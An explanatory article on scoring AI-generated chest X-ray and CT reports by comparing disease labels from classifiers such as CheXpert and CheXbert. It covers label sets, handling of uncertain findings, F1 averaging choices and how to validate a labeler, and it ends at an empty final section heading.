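# Scoring generated medical reports with disease-label classifiers

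## How disease labels are used to score a generated report

When a patient has an X-ray or a scan, a radiologist studies the images and writes a report for the doctor who ordered them. AI systems can now draft these reports from the images, and anyone who builds or buys such a system needs to know how often its drafts are right. Radiologists can check the drafts by hand, but a test set may hold thousands of studies, and developers may want to retest every new version, so there is interest in scoring the drafts automatically.

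One common way to score an AI system's report (the generated report) is to compare its disease labels with those of the radiologist's own report of the same study (the reference report). A program called a labeler reads each report and outputs, for each condition on a fixed list (the label set), whether the text states it, denies it or leaves it open. The better the two sets of labels agree, the higher the label score. Most of the research concerns chest X-rays.

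### Reports and the systems that write them

Most of the medical content in a radiology report is in two sections, the findings and the impression. The findings section describes what the image shows, both normal and abnormal. The impression briefly summarizes what matters most right away (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). Reports can also include shorter sections, such as the indication (why the doctor ordered the study) and the comparison (which earlier studies the radiologist consulted). Radiologists don't always fill in every section. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) counted an impression in nearly all of 187,711 chest X-ray reports from Stanford, but a findings section in only 47,328.

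The labels depend on which section of a report is used. Gu, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *CheX-GPT*, had radiologists label the findings and impression sections of 500 reports separately. Fractures appeared in 49 findings sections but only 9 impressions, because an impression leaves out what the radiologist considers minor. An evaluator who compared a generated findings section with a reference impression would therefore count some correct labels as errors.

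As for the generators, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of numerical features. A text decoder, often a large language model, then writes the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token in light of the image features and the text so far. In symbols, the probability of a whole report is a product:

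p(report | image) = p(token 1 | image) × p(token 2 | token 1, image) × p(token 3 | tokens 1–2, image) × …

Training raises this probability for the reports that radiologists wrote. Many systems also take in the indication or the patient's previous report. Training rewards text that looks like a radiologist's, but such text can be wrong. For example, a system that lacks the earlier study often invents a comparison with it.

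### Why counting shared words fails

The oldest automatic scores, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, come from research on translation and summarization. They measure how many words, or short runs of words, the generated text shares with the reference. Gu and colleagues give the standard example of how this can fail, the pair "There is pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax". (A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall.) If the second sentence is the reference and a system produces the first, all three generated words occur in the reference, and they cover three of its four words. The harmonic mean of those two fractions is 0.86 out of 1, even though the generated sentence states the opposite of the truth. "The pleural space contains no air" would be correct, but it would score only 0.20 because the one word it shares with the reference is "no".

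Matching longer runs of words helps less than one might hope. In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out that "no" is often far from the disease it negates, because radiologists tend to rule out several conditions in one sentence. They also trained a language model on reports alone and scored its output against real reports. It reached a ROUGE score of 0.272, compared with 0.306 for their full system, which also used the images. A program could therefore get most of the ROUGE score without any information about the patient. These systems date from 2019, but radiologists still use the stock phrasing that produced this result.

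### The method in four steps

Label scoring tries to get past the wording to the medical statements:

1. Run the labeler over the reference report, and record a status for every condition in the label set.
2. Run the same labeler over the generated report.
3. Match the two outputs label by label, and note for each condition whether the reports agree.
4. Add up the agreements and disagreements over all the studies in the test set, and summarize them in a few numbers.

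The best-known label set is the 14 observations that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) chose in *CheXpert* for their clinical relevance and frequency in reports. The table lists each one with a plain definition and the share of studies in the CheXpert training data where it is marked present.

| Label | Meaning | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Support Devices | tubes, lines, pacemakers and the like | 56.4% |
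| Lung Opacity | any area of lung that looks whiter than it should | 49.4% |
| Pleural Effusion | fluid between lung and chest wall | 40.3% |
| Edema | excess fluid in the lung itself | 26.1% |
| Atelectasis | partial collapse of lung tissue | 15.6% |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart | 12.3% |
| Pneumothorax | air between lung and chest wall | 9.2% |
| No Finding | no abnormality reported | 8.9% |
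| Consolidation | air spaces filled with fluid, pus or cells | 6.8% |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | widened outline of the heart and central chest | 4.8% |
| Fracture | broken bone, recent or old | 3.9% |
| Lung Lesion | nodule, mass or similar | 3.7% |
| Pneumonia | lung infection | 2.4% |
| Pleural Other | other abnormality of the lung's lining | 1.3% |

Each condition gets one of four statuses. "Moderate bilateral effusions" makes Pleural Effusion *present*, and "no evidence of pulmonary edema" makes Edema *absent*. If a pattern "may represent" edema, Edema is *uncertain*. A condition that doesn't appear in the text is *not mentioned*, or blank. The exception is No Finding, which can only be present or blank. The CheXpert labeler marks it present when it labels no disease as present or uncertain, so a report that describes a pacemaker and clear lungs can still be labeled No Finding.

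Whether a healthy patient's report yields "absent" or "not mentioned" depends a good deal on which findings radiologists customarily rule out in writing. In Chambon and colleagues' counts, radiologists explicitly ruled out pneumothorax in the reports for 25% of the images and atelectasis for 0.6%, although they look for both. So evaluators often reduce the statuses to two before matching. *REVA-PO* (2026), a paper on training report generators, uses a typical rule, counting "present" as 1 and "absent", "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as 0.

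### One pair by hand

Irvin and colleagues print a sample report with their labeler's output, and we can use that report as the reference. The radiologist found an unremarkable heart outline and a diffuse net-like pattern in the lungs that might be an atypical infection or old scarring, but no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax. The radiologist also found some wear in the lumbar spine and old rib fractures on the right.

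Suppose an AI system wrote this about the same image: "The cardiomediastinal silhouette is normal. There are diffuse reticular opacities in both lungs. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The third column below shows the labels a labeler would produce if it classified this text correctly. Neither text mentions the other seven conditions.

| Label | Reference | Generated | Result |
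|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | absent | absent | true negative |
| Lung Opacity | present | present | true positive |
| Consolidation | absent | not mentioned | true negative |
| Pneumonia | uncertain | not mentioned | true negative |
| Pneumothorax | absent | absent | true negative |
| Pleural Effusion | absent | present | false positive |
| Fracture | present | not mentioned | false negative |

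A true positive (TP) is a condition that both reports have as present. If only the generated report has it, the result is a false positive (FP), and if only the reference has it, a false negative (FN). Everything else is a true negative. From these counts come the three usual numbers:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the conditions in the generated report that the reference confirms;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the conditions in the reference that the generated report includes;
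- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. The pair above has one TP, one FP and one FN, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. These scores depend on the folding rule. Chambon and colleagues counted uncertain as present when they compared labelers. Under that rule, the missing pneumonia becomes a second false negative and F1 drops to 0.4.

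In practice evaluators keep the counts for each label separately across the test set. Say that in 100 studies the reference reports have 40 pleural effusions, the generated reports have 30, and 24 of these coincide. Then TP is 24, FP is 6 and FN is 16. Precision is 0.80, recall 0.60 and F1 0.69. (How to combine 14 such F1 values into one is a separate decision, and it can move the result a lot.)

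These formulas rightly omit true negatives. Most patients lack most conditions, so a system can collect true negatives by reporting no conditions. Liu and colleagues reported plain accuracy, the share of all label decisions that match, and on their main dataset a rule that declares every patient free of every condition scored 0.828. Their own system, when trained for label agreement alone, scored 0.868. A baseline that copies the report of the most similar training image scored 0.818, less than that rule. F1, computed from their pooled precision and recall, puts the copying baseline ahead of the trained system. The baseline had a precision of 0.383 and a recall of 0.400, for an F1 of 0.39, while the trained system had a precision of 0.634 and a recall of 0.227, for an F1 of 0.33. The trained system was right more often when it named a condition, but it named far fewer of the conditions that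 were present.

### How "clinical efficacy" got its name

These labelers were first built to produce training data for image classifiers, not to score generated reports. Developers needed hundreds of thousands of labeled X-rays, and paying experts to label images is expensive, as *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) notes. Hospitals already had a written report for every image, so a program that could turn reports into labels would supply the training data almost for free. Irvin and colleagues built the CheXpert labeler, a set of hand-written rules, to do this for 224,316 radiographs. Smit, Jain and colleagues intended its successor, *CheXbert* (2020), for the same use. It is a neural network that learned first from the rule-based labeler's output and then from a small set of reports that radiologists had labeled.

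The second use began soon after CheXpert appeared in January 2019. By April, Liu and colleagues were running its labeler over generated reports and discussing the results under the heading "clinical efficacy metrics". *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2020) shortened this to CE and reported precision, recall and F1 over the 14 categories, with an F1 of 0.276 for its best system. Later papers kept both the abbreviation and the format. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (November 2026) still compares generators by precision, recall and 14-label F1, alongside word-overlap scores and some newer measures.

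In medicine, "efficacy" usually means that a treatment works on patients, but a clinical efficacy (CE) score measures agreement between two texts. The labeler used to compute CE also varies between papers. *Automated Radiology Report Generation Based on Topic-Keyword Semantic Guidance* (2025) uses CheXbert, while *REVA-PO* (2026) uses the original CheXpert rules.

### The public collections

Chen and colleagues computed CE only on MIMIC-CXR, because their other dataset had a different labeling scheme. MIMIC-CXR remains the standard test bed. It contains 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 studies at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with their reports. CheXpert Plus adds the report texts to Stanford's CheXpert images and covers 64,725 patients. It has no official test split, so *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit of report scores, uses its validation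 set, where only 74 studies have a findings section. *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) provides 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients from 79 sites in the United States, with a public test set of 10,000, so it can be used to test whether a system copes with more than one hospital's images and habits.

The main CT collection is CT-RATE, from the University of Zurich's Department of Quantitative Biomedicine. It links 25,692 chest CT scans with their reports, according to the department's *Generalist AI for 3D CT*. Its own set of 18 labels includes emphysema, hiatal hernia and calcified coronary arteries. A labeler called RadBERT extracted them from the reports, according to *CT-AGRG* (2024). Results on CT-RATE are not always comparable. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) uses a corrected validation set of 3,002 image volumes and warns that several published systems used an older list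 of 3,039, or counted each study once.

### What the method takes for granted

A label score equals clinical correctness only if several things hold, and none of them holds fully.

The score depends on the labeler classifying both the generated report and the reference correctly. Smit and colleagues found a case where the CheXpert rules labeled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture. A generated report containing that phrase would receive a false positive for fracture, even though it ruled fracture out. If the reference contained the same phrase, the two errors would match and count as a correct result.

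The reference report also has to be correct and complete. If the radiologist left out an old rib fracture and the AI system mentioned it, the system would lose points for a correct finding. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists who looked at the images each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels they checked. This suggests that reference reports may contain errors or omissions, though some of the disagreement may come from the labeler instead.

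The label set also has to include the findings that matter clinically. None of the 14 labels covers the worn lumbar spine in the sample report, which is probably harmless. There is also no label for free gas under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel; Gu and colleagues added one to their own set. The 14 labels also leave out size, side and change over time, so a generated report that puts a large effusion on the wrong side of the chest is still scored as a true positive.

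## Choosing, building and testing a labeler

An evaluator can download an existing labeler or build a new one. Developers have built labelers by writing rules, training a text classifier on labeled reports, or prompting a large language model. CheXbert is the usual choice for English chest X-ray reports, and comparing a new system with published scores generally requires it. But other labelers have outperformed it in some tests, and an evaluator who cares about findings outside its 14 labels needs another labeler, such as SRR-BERT, which has 55.

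### Writing rules

The rule-based CheXpert labeler still matters because some papers score reports with it and because CheXbert learned from its output. It works in three stages.

The labeler first searches the report for mentions of each condition. Several radiologists compiled a long list of phrases to cover the various ways reports refer to the same condition. Irvin and colleagues searched only the impression section.

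The labeler then classifies each mention as present, absent or uncertain. It parses the sentence into a graph of which words depend on which, so that a rule can connect a "no" with a condition several words away. It first tries some of the uncertainty rules, then the negation rules, then the remaining uncertainty rules. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". An early uncertainty rule matches "cannot exclude", so the output is "uncertain". If the negation rules came first, the output would be "absent", because one of them treats "exclude" followed by a condition as a denial. A mention that matches no rule counts as present.

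Finally, the labeler combines all mentions of a condition into one label for the report. If any mention is classified as present, the label is present. If none is present but at least one is uncertain, the label is uncertain. If all are absent, the label is absent, and if the report doesn't mention the condition, the label is blank. For example, "Small left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion." is labeled present for Pleural Effusion, regardless of sentence order.

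These defaults make some errors predictable. If a radiologist denies a condition in words that no rule covers, the labeler outputs "present". If the report names the condition in words missing from the phrase list, the label stays blank. Smit and colleagues found that the rule-based labeler left Cardiomegaly blank for the misspelling "cariomegaly" and for "mildly enlarged heart".

Irvin and colleagues tested the labeler on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled. They had not used any of these patients' reports to write the rules. The average F1 across labels was 0.948 for detecting mentions of a condition, 0.899 for negation and 0.770 for uncertainty, though F1 for uncertain Lung Opacity was only 0.286.

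Some "uncertain" labels also come from deliberate but odd labeling rules. Irvin and colleagues label "heart size is stable" as uncertain because a stable heart may be normal or enlarged. An evaluator who counts uncertain labels as present would score that heart as abnormal.

### Training a classifier

CheXbert replaces the rules with BERT, a neural network that converts a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and that developers can train further for a particular task. CheXbert takes in at most 512 tokens of a report and computes one vector for the whole text. Fourteen small output layers, one per label, turn that vector into a probability for each of the four statuses, or two in the case of No Finding. The most probable status becomes the label. Training adjusts the network to reduce

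loss = − Σₖ log pₖ(correct status of condition k), summed over the 14 labels,

so a single labeled report trains all 14 output layers at once.

Getting enough correct statuses is hard. To solve this, Smit and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce the CheXpert rules' labels on 190,460 Stanford reports, which required no work from radiologists. They then took 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled, trained the network further on three quarters of them, and used the rest to pick the best version.

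To stretch the small set, they doubled it by back-translation: a translation program turned each report into German and back into English, which gives a new wording for the same labels. "Multiple right-sided rib fractures" became "several rib fractures of the right side". The copies were far from perfect. A physician who checked 100 of them found the meaning fully preserved in 60 and seriously changed in 14. They helped anyway, as the scores on 687 hand-labeled MIMIC-CXR reports show:

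| Labeler | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on radiologists' labels only | 0.705 |
| CheXpert rules | 0.743 |
| BERT trained on the rules' labels only | 0.755 |
| BERT trained on both | 0.775 |
| The same, with back-translation | 0.795 |
| CheXbert (the same, starting from a BERT already trained on biomedical text) | 0.798 |
| A second radiologist | 0.805 |

For each condition, Smit and colleagues computed separate F1 values for "present", "absent" and "uncertain" and averaged them, weighted by how often each status occurs. They then averaged the results over the 14 conditions. This F1 differs slightly from the one used to score generated reports.

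CheXbert's gain over the rules is 0.055 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.070), and it scored 0.007 below the radiologist's 0.805. Two radiologists had labeled the 687 reports, and the team treated the first radiologist's labels as correct and scored the second's against them. So 0.805 measures how well two radiologists agree on what a report states, and CheXbert agrees with the first about as well as the second does. CheXbert matched the first radiologist on slightly more labels than the second did, a difference of 118 out of 9,618.

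CheXbert's scores vary widely between labels. It scored 0.940 for Atelectasis and 0.928 for Pneumothorax, but 0.664 for Lung Lesion, 0.640 for No Finding and 0.534 for Pleural Other. Its biggest gain over the rule-based labeler was for Pneumonia (0.151). It did slightly worse than the rule-based labeler for Lung Lesion and Lung Opacity, though those differences are within the margin of error.

### Prompting a language model

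A large language model can label reports without training on labeled examples. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to list all the abnormalities in a report, and included 20 worked examples in the prompt. A simple rule-based program then sorted the answers into 13 categories. The team built up the examples by running the prompt, looking for repeated mistakes and adding an example to correct each one.

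Both the examples and the sorting program improved results on findings sections. The full method reached a macro F1 of 0.904, which dropped to 0.836 without the examples and to 0.803 when GPT-4 did the sorting as well.

Gu and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 50,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, which they chose by keyword to include enough rare conditions. They used these labels to train CheX-GPT, a small classifier that has CheXbert's design and started from CheXbert's weights. It outputs only "present" or "not present". The table compares the labelers on the 500 reports that the team's radiologists labeled by hand, over the ten categories that all the labelers can output.

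| Labeler | Macro F1, findings | Macro F1, impression |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 0.765 | 0.796 |
| CheXbert | 0.759 | 0.799 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.830 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4 | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| CheX-GPT | 0.904 | 0.928 |

CheXbert scores much lower here than the language models, partly because its label definitions differ from those used in the hand labels. Gu and colleagues count a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs) as a pleural lesion, but CheXbert doesn't, and its F1 for that category is 0.395. Excluding the category narrows its gap to CheX-GPT on findings from 0.145 to 0.101. The hand labels also count doubtful findings as present, and treating CheXbert's uncertain labels the same way raises its findings score to 0.799. Some of the gap reflects real errors, such as labeling an effusion as present when the report described it as resolved.

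A language model is not automatically a better labeler. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, and tested it on 687 radiologist-labeled MIMIC-CXR reports. It scored 0.901 and CheXbert scored 0.905, a difference that chance could easily explain. Abdullah and Kim had hoped to benefit from the model's much larger input limit of 32,000 tokens, but chest X-ray reports rarely need it. Only 3 of the 190,460 impressions in CheXbert's training collection were longer than 512 tokens.

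Abdullah and Kim's 0.905 for CheXbert is also far above the 0.798 that Smit and colleagues reported, although both describe the same kind of test set and the same formula. Pleural Other, which few reports mention, rose from 0.534 to 0.962. Counting blank labels in the average could explain that rise, because blanks are easy to get right for a rarely mentioned condition, but it wouldn't explain why Atelectasis fell from 0.940 to 0.866. Until someone reconciles the two sets of scores, it is safest to compare labelers only within one paper.

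### Cost, repeatability and privacy

Any of these labelers is fast enough for a test set of a few thousand reports. On one processor core, the CheXpert rules took 36 hours to label 190,460 impressions, and CheXbert took 3.7 hours. With a graphics card, CheXbert took 18 minutes. Gu and colleagues needed four days to label 50,000 reports with GPT-4 and five minutes with CheX-GPT. Their human expert took 25 hours to label 500 reports, so 50,000 would have taken 104 days of nonstop work.

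Rules and trained classifiers also have the advantage that the same version normally gives the same labels for the same text. A language model may not, because many setups choose words partly at random, and a company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it. An evaluator can reduce the randomness, record the exact prompt and model version, and label a sample twice to see how much the labels change. Training a small classifier on the language model's labels, as with CheX-GPT, also solves the problem for later users because they can all run the same file.

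A labeler that runs on the evaluator's own computers is preferable for privacy, because reports contain patient information and even de-identified collections such as MIMIC-CXR come with data use agreements. CheXbert runs on an ordinary computer. Language models used to be harder to run locally, but many now have downloadable weights. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one of these models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to extract findings from 400 reports. They used local machines to run every model that processed the data.

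### CT reports and other languages

On CT-RATE, a chest CT collection, evaluators usually run the 18-label RadBERT classifier over both the generated and the reference reports. Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Resolution Meets Reduction*. They also wanted to score reports on Merlin, a collection of 25,494 abdominal CT scans with reports, but found no suitable labeler that needed little compute. About 45% of Merlin's reports are longer than 512 tokens, so they chose ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts longer texts. They trained it on 20,361 reports to detect 30 abnormalities, using labels from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI.

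Their labeler reached a macro F1 of 0.957 on 5,125 held-out reports. This score is higher than any in the tables above, but it measures agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, not with radiologists. If GPT-OSS-120B regularly misread some phrase, the labeler would probably learn the same mistake, and the test would count it as correct.

Suprijadi and colleagues also departed from the usual scoring method. They ran the new labeler on the generated reports but kept GPT-OSS-120B's labels for the references, so a generator that copied every reference word for word would score 0.957 instead of 1. This hardly matters yet, since their best system scored 0.490, but it would if generators' scores approached 0.957.

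For other languages, developers have mostly adapted the English designs. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) adapts CheXpert's rules to German. Its F1 for individual conditions ranged from 0.8 to 0.995 for finding mentions, but from 0.624 to 0.981 for negation and from 0.353 to 0.725 for uncertainty. *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023) used CheXbert's approach, training a network first on rule-made labels and then on hand-made ones. The network beat the rules on all three tasks, with a mean F1 of 0.94 against 0.91 for mentions, 0.89 against 0.82 for negation and 0.61 against 0.51 for uncertainty.

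Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *A Disease Labeler for Chinese Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, built a labeler to compute clinical efficacy scores for Chinese reports. It has 14 labels and two BERT encoders, one for the report and one for clinical information about the patient. The second encoder may help when labeling a dataset, but it's risky for scoring because the generated report and the reference share the same clinical information. If the labeler infers a disease from that information, both reports will get that label even if the generated one never mentions the disease. An evaluator could check for this by leaving the clinical information blank and seeing whether the score drops.

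### Testing a labeler before using it

Published F1 values don't settle whether a labeler suits a new project. CheXbert's developers tuned it on radiologists' reports, mostly impressions, from one hospital, and Gu and colleagues found that it did worse on findings sections. A generated report may differ from both. The safest check is a hand-labeled sample of the text that the labeler will have to score:

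1. Write down the labeling conventions: which section to label, whether "uncertain" counts as present, and what to do with borderline terms. Gu and colleagues had to decide, for instance, whether a rib "deformity" is a fracture and whether a granuloma is a nodule.
2. Draw a random sample of studies from the test set. For each one, take the reference report and the generated report from every system in the comparison.
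3. Shuffle the reports and remove anything that identifies their source. Have two radiologists label them independently from the text alone, without the image or the labeler's output, and then settle their disagreements.
4. Run the labeler and compute precision, recall and F1 for each label, separately for the reference reports and for each system's reports.
5. Next to each F1, give the support, meaning the number of reports in which the radiologists marked the condition present.
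6. Read the errors.

Step 4 keeps the sources separate because a pooled F1 can hide poor labeling on one of them. Suppose one system often writes "heart size at the upper limit of normal" and the labeler marks this as an enlarged heart. The labeler might still have a high pooled F1, but its errors would put that system at a disadvantage in the comparison.

The support matters because an F1 based on a handful of cases means little. Only 4 of the findings sections in Gu and colleagues' test set mention free gas under the diaphragm. GPT-4 and CheX-GPT both scored 0.857 on this label, which is the F1 for catching three of the four cases with no false alarms. One more correct label would have raised the score to 1. The impression sections had only one case, and both labelers scored 1.

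Even a fairly large sample can lack some of the cases needed to test a labeler. Johnson and colleagues had 687 hand-labeled reports but couldn't test uncertainty detection for Lung Opacity, Pleural Other or Support Devices, because the annotators hadn't marked any of these as uncertain.

Suppose an evaluator has 300 reference reports, of which 90 state a pleural effusion and 12 a fracture. The labeler finds 75 of the effusions and 10 of the fractures, so its recall is 0.83 for both. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.90 for effusion and from about 0.55 to 0.95 for fracture. The fracture result could come from a good labeler or from one that misses nearly half of the cases.

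Labeling thousands of random reports to find more fractures would take a long time. Gu and colleagues' expert took about three minutes per report, and at that speed each radiologist would need 30 hours to label just 300 reference reports and 300 generated ones. A faster way to measure precision is to have a radiologist check a random sample of the reports that the labeler marked as positive for fracture.

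Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are among the reports that the labeler didn't mark positive. An evaluator can look for them with a keyword search or by checking reports on which two labelers disagree. Both methods can find useful errors, but neither gives a random sample, so the results shouldn't be included in the same F1 score. A keyword search also misses any wording the evaluator didn't think of.

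Reading a labeler's individual errors is often more informative than looking at its average scores. It also helps to test the labeler on a few sentences that have caused errors before, such as ones with a resolved effusion, a "top-normal" heart, a removed catheter, a misspelled disease name, or a list of conditions after a single "no".

There is no standard threshold for how accurate a labeler must be. The agreement between the two radiologists before they settled their differences gives a realistic ceiling, which can be fairly low, as the 0.805 in Smit and colleagues' test suggests. Below that ceiling, the accuracy needed depends on how close the compared systems are, since small labeler errors can matter when two systems are nearly tied.

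### Adapting a labeler to new text

If the test goes badly, the evaluator can train the labeler further on the new kind of text. Huang and colleagues did this with CheXbert. Their report generator, ARIVE, writes out its reasoning before the report, and they wanted to label both. The reasoning reads quite differently from a radiology report. The training texts were first-person accounts that go through the image region by region and average 400 words. GPT-OSS-120B produced them by rewriting radiologists' reports.

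Huang and colleagues trained CheXbert further on these texts for eight epochs (passes through the training data). They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, with no patient's texts in both parts. This separation matters because one patient's reports often repeat the same findings in nearly the same words. With uncertain labels counted as present, the adapted labeler reached a micro F1 of 0.918 and a macro F1 of 0.906.

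These numbers are encouraging, but they leave some doubt about how well the labeler works on ARIVE's own reasoning. The test set held roughly 48,000 texts, too many to label by hand, so the correct labels presumably came from a program. The test texts were also GPT-OSS-120B's rewrites, not ARIVE's output. Length may be another problem. The longest training texts run to 823 words and CheXbert's limit is 512 tokens, so it could miss the end of a long text. Since Huang and colleagues give no score for the original CheXbert on the same texts, it also isn't clear how much the extra training helped. Running both the old and new labelers on a few hundred hand-labeled samples of ARIVE's own reasoning would answer most of these questions.

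## Turning labels into a score

Two teams can run the same labeler on the same reports and publish different F1 values, because the score depends on how they treat uncertain findings, which labels they include and how they average across labels. Published work differs on all three choices.

### From four statuses to two

F1 needs a yes or a no for each condition, so the evaluator has to convert "uncertain" into one of these or make it a separate label. Suppose the reference report mentions "possible atelectasis". The result then depends on the rule:

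| Generated report | Uncertain = present | Uncertain = absent | Uncertain = separate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "atelectasis" | true positive | false positive | one false positive, one false negative |
| "possible atelectasis" | true positive | true negative | true positive |
| no mention | false negative | true negative | false negative |

If uncertain labels count as present, the score doesn't reflect how confident the generated report is. If they count as absent, a generator can avoid all false positives by hedging every finding, though its recall will suffer. Treating uncertain as a separate label penalizes overconfidence more than omission. When the reference report is uncertain about atelectasis, asserting it firmly counts as two errors, while omitting it counts as one.

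The rule for uncertain labels matters most for conditions that radiologists often hedge about. In the CheXpert training data, Irvin and colleagues count 29,333 studies with atelectasis present and 29,377 with atelectasis uncertain. Counting uncertain as present doubles the share of positive studies, from 15.6% to 31.3%. For pleural effusion the share rises only from 40.3% to 45.4%, and for fracture it barely changes.

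In the RadEval toolkit, the file that computes F1-CheXbert (*f1chexbert.py*) counts uncertain findings as present, unlike *REVA-PO*. RadEval's version of F1-SRR-BERT follows the third rule. The toolkit's main script, posted on Hugging Face, loads a version of SRR-BERT that has a separate label for each status, such as "Cardiomegaly (Uncertain)".

Blank labels cause less disagreement. Like *REVA-PO*, RadEval treats them as absent, so a generated report loses nothing by leaving out "no pneumothorax".

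CheXbert, the labeler by Smit and colleagues, writes its output file with 1 for present, 0 for absent, −1 for uncertain and "not a number" for blank. A script that counts every value other than zero as positive would therefore count every blank as a disease.

### Fourteen labels or five

Many papers report F1 over all 14 CheXpert labels (F1-14), over five of them (F1-5), or both. The five are atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion, according to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. RadEval uses the same five.

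The usual five labels aren't the five most common in the CheXpert training data. Consolidation ranks ninth, and the two most common labels, support devices and lung opacity, aren't among the five. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* nevertheless calls F1-5 the score for the five most common findings. A reader can't tell from the name "F1-5" which labels went into a score, so a paper should list them.

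The short list avoids some labels that CheXbert handles poorly, such as Lung Lesion and Pleural Other. But it also leaves out pneumothorax and fracture, so a generator could miss every case of both without lowering its score.

RadEval includes No Finding in its 14-label set but not in its five-label set. An evaluator can also drop it and score the other 13. Including it gives a generator credit for recognizing a normal study, which the other labels can't do because F1 ignores true negatives. But some mistakes then count twice. If the generated report adds an effusion to a normal study, it gets a false positive for Pleural Effusion and a false negative for No Finding.

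### Micro, macro and weighted averages

Take a test set with three labels and these counts:

| Label | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural Effusion | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Atelectasis | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Pneumothorax | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All three pooled | 50 | 31 | 22 | 0.65 |

The macro average is the unweighted mean of the three F1 values, (0.75 + 0.57 + 0) / 3 = 0.44. The micro average pools the counts and computes one F1 from them, 2 × 50 / (2 × 50 + 31 + 22) = 0.65. A support-weighted average weights each F1 by its label's number of positive references, here 40, 30 and 2. It also comes to 0.65, because pneumothorax has almost no weight.

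If the generator had caught one of the two pneumothoraces, F1 for that label would rise from 0 to 0.5. That change in a single report would raise the macro average from 0.44 to 0.61, but the micro average only from 0.65 to 0.66.

Pneumothorax can be an emergency, yet a generator can miss nearly all cases of it with little effect on its micro average. The macro average gives pneumothorax a third of the score, but two cases are far too few to measure how well the generator detects it. Publishing both averages and the counts for each label lets readers judge for themselves.

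Some evaluators compute macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores of the labels, while others average precision and recall over the labels first and compute F1 from those averages. In this example the second method gives 0.443 instead of 0.440, but the difference can be larger when precision and recall differ a lot between labels.

*CURE* (2026), a paper on report generation, gives micro- and macro-averaged F1 over 14 labels. The DeepSeek paper gives both averages for 14 labels and for five, and computes them with two labelers because CheXbert's performance varied on its data, which results in eight F1 values for one set of reports. RadEval outputs micro, macro and weighted F1-CheXbert for five labels and for 14, or six values in total.

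For SRR-BERT, RadEval's main script outputs only the weighted average. But its internal list of score names includes "samples_avg_f1-score", which would normally mean an average over reports, so anyone who relied on that list would describe the score wrongly.

### One score per report, and what to do with zero over zero

The evaluator can also compute F1 for each report across its labels and then take the mean over the test set, so that every report counts equally, whether its reference has one condition or six. The scores for individual reports also help in finding the worst ones.

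F1 is undefined for a normal study when neither report has a positive label, because TP, FP and FN are all zero. Suppose 60 of 100 studies are normal, the generator gets all of them right, and its mean F1 on the other 40 is 0.5. The average is 0.20 if undefined values count as 0, 0.80 if they count as 1, and 0.50 if the evaluator leaves those studies out. Including No Finding solves the problem if the labeler recognizes the normal reports, because each correct normal report then has one true positive, and the average is again 0.80.

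RadEval's F1-CheXbert code also gives each report a cruder score of 1 if all five labels match and 0 otherwise. On these 100 studies, a program that called every patient normal would average at least 0.60.

The same division by zero affects macro averages when a label has no positive case in either set of reports. RadEval's main script explicitly sets such values to 0 for SRR-BERT. Its CheXbert code uses the default in scikit-learn, the Python library that computes the averages, which is also 0. If a test set has positive cases for only 10 of the 14 labels, a generator that copied every reference word for word would get a macro F1 of 10/14, or 0.71.

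This can happen in practice. Pleural Other occurs in 1.3% of the CheXpert training data. At that rate, the 74 findings sections of the CheXpert Plus validation set would be expected to contain about one case.

Leaving out labels with an undefined F1 can make two generators' macro averages cover different labels. If one generator produces a false positive for a label with no reference cases, its F1 for that label is 0 and stays in the average. If a second generator never mentions the condition, its F1 is undefined and drops out. It is better to choose the labels from the reference reports before scoring, for example by requiring at least ten positive cases, and to report false positives for the excluded labels separately.

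### CheXbert vector similarity

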